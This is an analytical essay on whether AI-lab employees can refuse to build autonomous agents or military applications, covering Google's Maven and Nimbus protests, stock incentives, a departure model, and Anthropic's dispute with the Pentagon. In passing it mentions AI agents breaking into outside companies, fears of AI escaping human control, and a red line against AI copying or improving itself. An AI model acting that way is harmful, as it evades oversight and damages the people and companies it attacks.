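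Employees first lost some of their means of organising. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven. Laura Nolan said the company learned from the protest to restrict internal communication, and that it shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees further. This is one person's account, and because she had left Google, she may have heard part of it from former colleagues.

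If she is right, closing the lists not only hid the next secret contract but also made pluralistic ignorance more likely, because the Maven letter had partly served as a public count of objectors.

Google then showed that protesters could lose their jobs. In 2021 Google and Amazon had taken on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government and military. Employees held sit-ins against it at offices on both American coasts in 2024, and Google fired 50 people, according to *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025). That account comes from No Tech for Apartheid, the workers' campaign against the contract, so it is not a neutral source. A sit-in is also more disruptive than a letter, which makes it easier for an employer to justify firing people. But anyone at Google who was considering a protest now had reason to fear dismissal.

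On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. They also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security.

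The frameworks are a weak reason for dropping the promises, since Hassabis and Manyika do not name one that rules out weapons work. Their argument about competition is more serious, but it would also count against a promise to limit the autonomy of agents, because any restraint that slows a company could help a rival country. Hassabis had once advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose outcomes they disagreed with.

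The revision also changed the kind of rule Google followed. Under the 2018 text, employees could check a project against a list of forbidden applications. In the new text, Google promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It is much harder for employees to show that management has broken a promise to weigh benefits against risks than to show that a project falls under a forbidden application.

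No Tech for Apartheid accuses Google of changing the principles to win military contracts. Hassabis and Manyika did not give that reason, but Google signed a classified Pentagon contract the following year despite another staff letter.

### A binding norm or a cheap concession

The pledge lasted six years and eight months, from June 2018 to February 2025. One can take this as evidence that employees' norms can bind a large company for years. Google cited the principles when it gave up its JEDI bid, and Beatrice Nolan writes that the protest left the company wary of any project for the American defence industry. Outsiders may not see the whole effect, because they do not know which contracts Google never considered. Nearly seven years could be very useful to people who want only to delay a technology.

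But a pledge can last a long time if keeping it never requires giving up a contract. The best evidence that Google's pledge was binding would be a contract that Google wanted, could have won, and refused because of its principles. JEDI is the best candidate, but a doubtful one, because Google also lacked certifications and disliked the terms. The pledge also allowed most military business. When Google assessed uses of its technology, it considered whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or a custom system. It was more permissive about general-purpose tools, which include ordinary cloud computing, so it could sign Nimbus without breaking the pledge.

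The other interpretation is that Google gave up little money by dropping Maven. It gave way over a contract that brought in about $10 million a year, but fired people who protested against a $1.2 billion contract that it shared with Amazon. By 2024, however, employees also had fewer ways to organise and faced a weaker job market, and far fewer of them seem to have taken part in the protests. Belfield, writing before the reversal, attributed the early successes largely to a shared culture and the scarcity of AI staff. With only two contracts to compare, we cannot separate the effect of contract value from the effects of these changes.

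The record better fits the interpretation that Google conceded because it had little to lose. This explains why Google dropped Maven and kept Nimbus, and why it removed the pledge when military work had become more attractive. But without the protest, Google would probably have renewed the contract, since its sales team expected the work to grow, and there might have been no pledge to remove. A company whose revenue depends on autonomous agents would have much more to lose, so its engineers would need more leverage to get the same result.

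## How pay, turnover and replacement affect the power to refuse

The scarcity of AI staff, to which Belfield partly attributed the early protests' success, gave them bargaining power. This depends on how much one side can make the other lose by failing to agree, and how well it can bear its own losses. He judged AI staff on five factors, which he took from an article by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis:

1. Products and services. These mostly need constant upkeep, so an employer cannot easily sit out a dispute. Companies that sell to the public also have more to fear from bad publicity than a company like Palantir, which relies on large clients.
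2. The structure of bargaining. This favoured employers, since few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving.
3. The technology of production. Labs depended on highly skilled people and could not continue with a skeleton crew.
4. Economic conditions. Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.
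5. Commitment to collective action. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers.

Belfield expected most of these conditions to last, although he thought the supply of specialists would grow. A doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so most students who started when he was writing have now finished. Demand has also grown. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had 5,300 staff on 30 September 2026, more than five times the 940 or so it had when 2024 ended. But a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation is reducing headcounts across the industry, which makes internal protest harder. Leading specialists may therefore have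 more bargaining power than in 2018, and ordinary software engineers less.

Growth may also have weakened the commitment to collective action. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees joined after 2024. Belfield had wondered whether a larger community, whose members had not all spent years attending the same small conferences, would be as cohesive.

Bargaining still favours employers, with one odd exception. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a public share sale, describes a class of stock that gives employees votes on "certain limited matters". On most other matters the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's directors.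 If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, employees could protect it by withholding those votes, but this would not let employees stop a product.

The technology of production has changed most, because AI systems now write much of the labs' code.

### What a researcher gives up by leaving

High pay is a sign that a researcher is hard to replace, which gives her more power to refuse. A company would hardly pay her a million dollars a year if it could hire someone equally good for a third of that. But high pay also means she loses more money if she leaves. She can reduce this loss by taking a similar job at another lab, as Belfield noted. That helps if she objects to one company's conduct, but not if she refuses to build autonomous agents at all, because most of the other labs that would pay her as much are building them too.

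Much of the pay is in stock. A new employee receives shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, which vest (become hers to keep) only if she stays for a set time. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The remaining $48.1 billion averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 employees. That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, since the filing does not disclose individual holdings and people who joined early presumably hold far more. Anthropic also expected to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, over an average of about two years.

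Anthropic's share offering made it more expensive for employees to refuse work by quitting. In April 2026 selected shareholders, including current and former employees, could sell shares at $25.91. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at nearly $1.5 trillion, and that the price was $91.88 on 27 November. An engineer with 10,000 unvested shares would have forfeited about $259,000 by quitting in April and about $919,000, or three and a half times as much, by quitting in late November.

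Employees of other labs face similar incentives. SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*, 2026). In *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, Parekh expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

Vested stock works differently, because an employee keeps it when she leaves. Once she can sell it, she may no longer need a salary, and she can afford to refuse work she would otherwise have accepted. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If worried researchers stay at the company mainly for the money, more of them should leave after that. If few do, they are staying either for their unvested stock or for other reasons.

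An engineer who holds vested shares gains when the company does well. If she has $5 million in shares and a successful campaign against the company's main agent product lowers the share price by 10 per cent, she loses $500,000, whether she protests from inside or has already left. Planning to give the money away doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. According to Infobae, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches their donations with additional shares. An employee who hopes to fund vaccines with her shares may see a lower share price as a loss to the people who need the vaccines.

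### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and can escape human control. This objection makes his case more relevant to autonomous agents than most recorded refusals, but he did not propose a rule about how much autonomy an agent may have.

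Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees there have to stay for six months before any stock vests, which for him would have been early November, shortly before the company went public. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasts him with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably when their stock had vested.

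But Coxon still had stock in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had not given it up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, and he agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. Mowshowitz reported that by the day of Anthropic's share offering, Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. He has not disclosed the size of his OpenAI holding.

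His case shows that a researcher will sometimes leave just before a large payment. Such a sacrifice is hard to measure from outside, because he gave up stock in one lab but kept stock in its closest rival. Forfeiting an Anthropic grant is a much smaller sacrifice for someone with $10 million in OpenAI shares than for someone with none.

Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His post drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

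Days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Coxon later claimed that labs only pay "lip service" to slowing down, to avoid a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, employees have enough leverage to change what their companies say. They may not have enough to make them slow down, since Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will do so only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei may also have had other reasons for his call, as AI agents had recently broken into outside companies.

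### An illustrative model of departures

A simple model with illustrative numbers gives a rough idea of how much a group of departures might delay a project. In the model, research speed is Lᵃ, where L is the number of capable researchers as a share of the original team and a is 0.5. With a below 1, each additional researcher helps less than the one before, which seems reasonable because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers.

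If 20 per cent of researchers leave, speed falls to 0.8⁰·⁵, or about 89 per cent of its original level. A one-year project then takes 1/0.89 years, about six weeks longer. If the lab replaces half of those who left, speed is 0.9⁰·⁵, or about 95 per cent, and the delay is about three weeks. For the project to take twice as long, three quarters of the team would have to leave without being replaced.

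The same 20 per cent would delay the project by 13 weeks if a were 1, so that output rose in proportion to staff, and by three weeks if a were 0.25.

A growing company can replace staff quickly. Anthropic added about 4,360 people in 21 months, or about 200 a month. At that rate, it could replace a fifth of its workforce in about five months, although experienced researchers would surely take longer to find than salespeople.

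Losing a few very productive people can delay a project more than losing many ordinary ones. Suppose a team has 95 ordinary researchers and five who each contribute as much as ten, making it equivalent to 145 ordinary researchers. If 20 ordinary researchers leave, the project takes four weeks longer. If the five leave, it takes 12 weeks longer, and hiring five ordinary researchers in their place recovers less than two of those weeks. An objector trying to delay the project would do better to persuade those five than to collect signatures from everyone else. But the five probably have the most stock to lose, and management has the most reason to make them a generous offer.

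Computing power can also make up for lost researchers. Suppose a lab's speed is L⁰·⁵ × C⁰·⁵, where L is the number of researchers and C is computing power. A lab that loses 20 per cent of its researchers then needs 25 per cent more computing power to restore its old speed. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. However, computers it would have bought anyway do not offset departures, because a full team would have used them to go faster.

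AI systems might replace researchers directly. If a lab had 100 researchers and AI that did the work of another 100, it would lose only a tenth of its research labour if 20 researchers left. If AI instead multiplied what each researcher did but could not work alone, the lab would still lose a fifth.

| What happens | Research speed | Delay to a one-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% leave | 89% | 6 weeks |
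| 20% leave, half replaced | 95% | 3 weeks |
| The five most productive leave | 81% | 12 weeks |
| 20% leave, AI does the work of 100 researchers | 95% | 3 weeks |
| 20% leave, AI does the work of 400 researchers | 98% | 1 week |
| 20% leave, AI multiplies each person's work | 89% | 6 weeks |

A six-week delay may cost the company less than leaving costs the people who quit. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the delayed agent would have brought in a tenth of that, a six-week delay would lose the company about $780 million in sales. A fifth of the unvested options had a paper value of $9.6 billion in June. The company's other shareholders would gain from the departures, because the forfeited options would leave them owning a slightly larger share. This comparison is crude, as the leavers might hold much less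 than the average. It also leaves out investors, who might sell their shares if a fifth of the researchers left, and a 1 per cent fall in a $1.5 trillion valuation is $15 billion.

### Whether AI can replace those who refuse

The labs' published figures suggest they need less human labour for each piece of work. Mint, citing Anthropic's S-1, reports that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

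These figures come from a company that was trying to sell shares. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, because an engineer may accept a thousand lines that a better engineer would have written in fifty. Revenue per employee rose much less, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, though it also depends on prices and customers. The 90 per cent figure doesn't show who chose the problems or noticed that an experiment had gone wrong.

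Figures on research itself are more relevant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic classed this as work under human supervision and used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

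For now, AI seems to be increasing how much each person produces more than it is replacing people. If so, a company loses more output when an engineer leaves than it would have in 2024. Anthropic's S-1 lists failure to retain key staff as a risk to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, though companies routinely list this risk.

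Engineers who intend to refuse someday probably have more leverage now than they will later. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that builds better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet fully improve itself. As it gets closer to doing so, each engineer's departure will cause a smaller delay. The systems that replace engineers would themselves be autonomous agents, so engineers who build good research agents today make it easier for their employer to ignore their objections to building the next ones.

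A lab that automates nearly everything might still depend on a handful of people who check the agents' work. Any of them could cause a long delay by leaving. But management can find ten people who have no objections much more easily than a thousand.

### "Someone less careful will take my place"

One argument against refusing is that it only makes room for someone worse. The belief that a careful lab should stay ahead applies this argument to companies. Coxon attributed that belief to his Anthropic colleagues in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish. The argument can also apply to a single job, since the company might replace an objector who leaves with someone less careful.

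Whether an objector reduces the risk by leaving her job depends on the chance, p, that her employer finds an equally productive replacement and the risk, r, that the replacement's work creates, where the risk from her own work is 1. Leaving reduces the risk if p × r is less than 1. If the replacement would be 50 per cent more dangerous, leaving reduces the risk as long as the chance of finding one is below two thirds. If the replacement would be only 10 per cent more dangerous, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

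High pay counts against the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else would do the work, since it suggests that an equally good replacement is unlikely. An engineer can't consistently claim both that she deserves several million dollars because hardly anyone can do her job and that someone else would do it just as well if she refused.

The effect of leaving also depends on the job. Two equally skilled pretraining researchers probably make a model about equally capable, even if one worries more about the risks, so r is close to 1 and leaving rarely makes things worse. But good safety work reduces risk, so the danger increases if a safety researcher leaves and a worse one takes over. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back to a lab.

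Hiring statistics cannot settle the replacement argument as it applies to companies. Coxon replied that accepting the race requires extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and that employees of a private company should not take that gamble for everyone. He was hopeful about coordination because he thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American labs more feasible. The people he criticises could answer that labs may hope to coordinate without reaching an agreement, and that a careful lab that stops too early loses its influence over any agreement that follows.

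The argument can also help create the race it describes, because staff at each lab can cite the other's progress as proof that stopping would be useless. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Governments make the same argument. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Each side may be right about the other. But an engineer who relies on this argument needs evidence of what rivals would do if her lab slowed down, and their behaviour while it is racing is only partial evidence of that.

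### Who stays, and where the leavers go

Departures also change who is left to object. In the earlier example of a company with 100 engineers, 70 would refuse to build unsupervised agents if at least 50 of their colleagues did the same. Suppose that 25 of the 70 resign and the company replaces them with people who have no objection. Each of the remaining 45 objectors now has at most 44 colleagues who would join them, so none of them refuses. The resignations delay the project while the company hires, but they make a collective refusal less likely afterwards.

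This selection effect can continue for years, because the people who care most about a norm have the most reason to leave when their employer breaks it. Employers can strengthen the effect by hiring people who seem untroubled by the breach. A company that grows as fast as Anthropic could dilute the norm even without resignations, if its new employees care less about safety than the early ones did. But new employees may care at least as much, since a lab with a reputation for caution also attracts cautious people. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of that reputation.

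His move shows how researchers can sort themselves between labs. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well. If worried researchers tend to leave the less careful lab for the more careful one, the norm grows stronger where it is least needed. The more careful lab may then become more confident that it is the right one to win.

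A researcher who changes labs also takes her skills with her. Suppose two rival labs each have 100 researchers and would each finish an agent in a year. If 20 researchers move from one to the other, then under the model above, the lab they leave finishes about six weeks late. The lab they join now has 120 researchers, works about 10 per cent faster and finishes four and a half weeks early. The first agent therefore arrives sooner than if nobody had resigned.

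People who quit a lab can also found a competitor. Dario Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says former OpenAI employees created the company. According to Infobae, many of its early staff believed that building AI safely was the most important thing they could do in their careers. Five years later, Coxon named Anthropic as one of the two companies in the race he was refusing to join. Anthropic's defenders could reply that it is better to have another careful lab at the frontier than not to have one, but the departures still gave OpenAI a strong rival.

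## Refusal under national-security pressure

Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. A version of this argument counts against almost any refusal in AI. In 2026 the US government went further and punished a company that had refused to allow two military uses of its models.

### The argument from a rival state

The argument has three steps:

1. A rival state will build the technology whatever engineers here do.
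2. It matters for safety or liberty which state leads.
3. So refusing at home only changes who leads.

Critics doubt the claim that a rival will build autonomous military AI regardless, since mutual restraint was also stable in Carlsmith's example of two countries. Defenders of the claim reply that neither country could check whether the other was holding back. Satellites can count missile silos, but a government that promised to keep a person in charge of its military AI could break the promise with a software update. Verification is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't show that the rival is certain to race.

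Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that democracies should use AI for defence, but thinks they could also use it against their own citizens. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he asked for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The usual reply is that elected governments should draw those lines. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. However, the law may permit a great deal. Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities can already carry out what is in practice mass surveillance by buying personal data from brokers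 and having AI assemble it.

A refusal changes who leads only if it causes a delay longer than the lead. If the United States is eight months ahead and a fifth of the researchers at its leading lab resign, causing a six-week delay as in the earlier model, it is still about six and a half months ahead. Defenders of the national-security argument can answer that nobody knows the size of the lead and that the delays from separate refusals add up. Anyone who wants a long delay also has to address the argument, since a refusal big enough to cause one could lose the lead.

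The national-security argument is also about AI as a technology, while most refusals have been about particular uses of it. A country could lead in AI without letting it choose whom to kill. Defenders of the argument would say that autonomy is itself a military advantage, because a weapon that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. That is plausible for drones in combat but has little bearing on agents that run payrolls.

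### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time.

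In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, Amodei explained that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

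As models improve, surveillance becomes more worrying, but the objection that they are too unreliable for weapons becomes weaker, so Anthropic might one day drop its limit on weapons without changing its principles. That limit is closer to a rule about autonomy than anything in the Maven protest, but it covers only killing. Anthropic sells Claude to other customers as an agent that can carry out tasks without ongoing direction.

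In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the radio station WFMD reported. If he meant it, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should decide. Michael later complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage. That goes well beyond the two limits in the court record.

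On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

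Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down the designation made under one of the laws.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the second designation, was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it",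 according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems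 and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude.

If the ruling stands, it could affect engineers who build limits into agents. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the judges read "manipulate" in the statute to include arranging or controlling a product. Under that reading, an agent that requires human approval before it acts might count as a risk, at least if the Pentagon wanted it to act alone, though no court has decided such a case.

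### The other companies and their staff

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Trump's order, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "all lawful use". OpenAI employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

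Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter on how the Pentagon was playing the companies against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The signatories were trying to solve the problem of Bicchieri's conditional followers, who hold out only if they expect others to. Google's engineers could learn from the letter that many of OpenAI's engineers agreed with them. But engineers don't sign their companies' contracts, and Google's management still had no assurance that OpenAI's management, which had just said yes to the Pentagon, would refuse.

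In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and a Google DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand by early May. That is about a quarter of the number who signed the Maven letter, though Google is now a much larger company. Google's management told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

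The contract covers both of Anthropic's concerns. It states that Google's AI "is not intended for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee, and that it "should not be used for" either purpose. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. The contract therefore gives Google no power to act on either concern.

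### Whose refusal changed a contract

| Who objected | What they did | Known effect on contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leadership | Rejected "all lawful uses" | Kept two limits and lost the Pentagon's business |
| OpenAI's staff | Protested; at least one senior employee resigned | Management promised to renegotiate parts of the deal |
| Staff of Google and OpenAI | Signed a joint letter | None |
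| Google's staff | Signed a letter to management | None |

OpenAI is the only case here in which staff may have improved the terms. In July it published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which of these exclusions the renegotiation added. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the company's assurances. Customers were also protesting, and management may have cared more about lost subscriptions than about unhappy engineers.

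Anthropic's leaders did not have to persuade anyone above them, so a few people could make the company refuse at once. Employees may still have influenced the decision, even without writing a letter. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and a company that uses such a purpose to recruit people might lose many of them if it abandoned that purpose. There is no direct evidence of this influence, and such evidence would be hard to find.

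The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September, about six and a half months after Trump's order. Refusal in this case shifted the work to other American companies, not to a rival state, so it did not test the national-security argument. That argument would have applied if every American lab had refused, as the joint letter's signatories hoped.

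Anthropic had some leverage because the government wanted its best model. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws in software, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration divided over the company in September, with the Pentagon standing by the ban after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Demand for the model kept Anthropic in business with parts of the government but did not get the Pentagon to accept the two limits.

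### What a state can do that an employer cannot

A government can punish a company through its other customers, whereas an employer who fires an engineer usually has no say over whom she works for next. The contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic feared that the ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

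CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions, an estimate from a lawsuit in which the company gains by showing harm. Its November share price shows that the ban clearly did not ruin it. But Lin's injunction had limited the damage within a month, and a smaller company might not have survived that month or been able to afford the lawyers.

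Punishing a company can also silence people who work elsewhere. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage "professional debate" about AI's risks. Such debate matters for norms because engineers learn what their colleagues expect partly by hearing them argue.

Governments also control who may do classified work. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. Such a slow process makes a supplier harder to replace if few others have been through it. But the supplier also has a clearance to lose, and the government can bring in any company that already has one.

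The government's strongest tool is legal compulsion. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise national defence contracts. He would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and made it supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that this is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to national security a few days later.

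The government never carried out the threat, so nobody knows whether courts would have allowed it. The Act does not apply to employment contracts, so it could force a company to take an order but could not force an engineer to stay and fill it. Individual refusal might then matter more than the company's, though how much more depends on the work. Deleting two sentences from a usage policy takes no engineers, while retraining a model to stop refusing certain tasks takes a few, and a government would need to find only that many who were willing.

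### What secrecy hides from staff

The Maven protest grew out of a post on an internal mailing list. Revealing a classified project is a crime, so starting a protest against one takes much more courage. Employees may not even know that a contract exists. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about Google's deal, because management had never clearly announced it, and that some had not heard of the letter against it.

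Managers may know little more than their staff about what happens after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how it uses Claude. A monitor in the government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The two limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or detect a breach.

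Even asking questions was risky, since Michael's memo justifying the designation complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. The incident turned out to be a comment by one unnamed executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had already confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

Suppose an engineer spent 2025 making Claude better at planning long tasks, perhaps with office work in mind. In January 2026 the American military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article citing Al Jazeera. She could not have refused to contribute to that operation, because she could not have known about it. To be sure of not contributing, she would have had to stop improving the model for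 everyone.

Secrecy weakens a norm about autonomy somewhat less than a norm about use, because an engineer knows whether she is removing an approval step even if she doesn't know who will benefit. But a customer such as the Pentagon or a contractor can undo her restraint by giving a model tools and letting it run unsupervised on a classified network that its developers can't see.

### Whether a norm could cross borders

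The rival-state argument would lose much of its force if engineers in both countries followed the same rule. The two staff letters of 2026 could not show such agreement, since their signatories worked for American companies. Some older evidence of it comes from senior scientists. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement of red lines. One of these is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

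This rule is about autonomy, and people from both countries signed it, so it is more relevant to agents than either staff letter. It is still far from a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The scientists gave up little by signing, and an engineer in San Francisco can't tell from their signatures what an engineer in Hangzhou will do when her manager asks for a self-improving agent. The two engineers can't see each other's work, and each government has reasons to keep that work secret.

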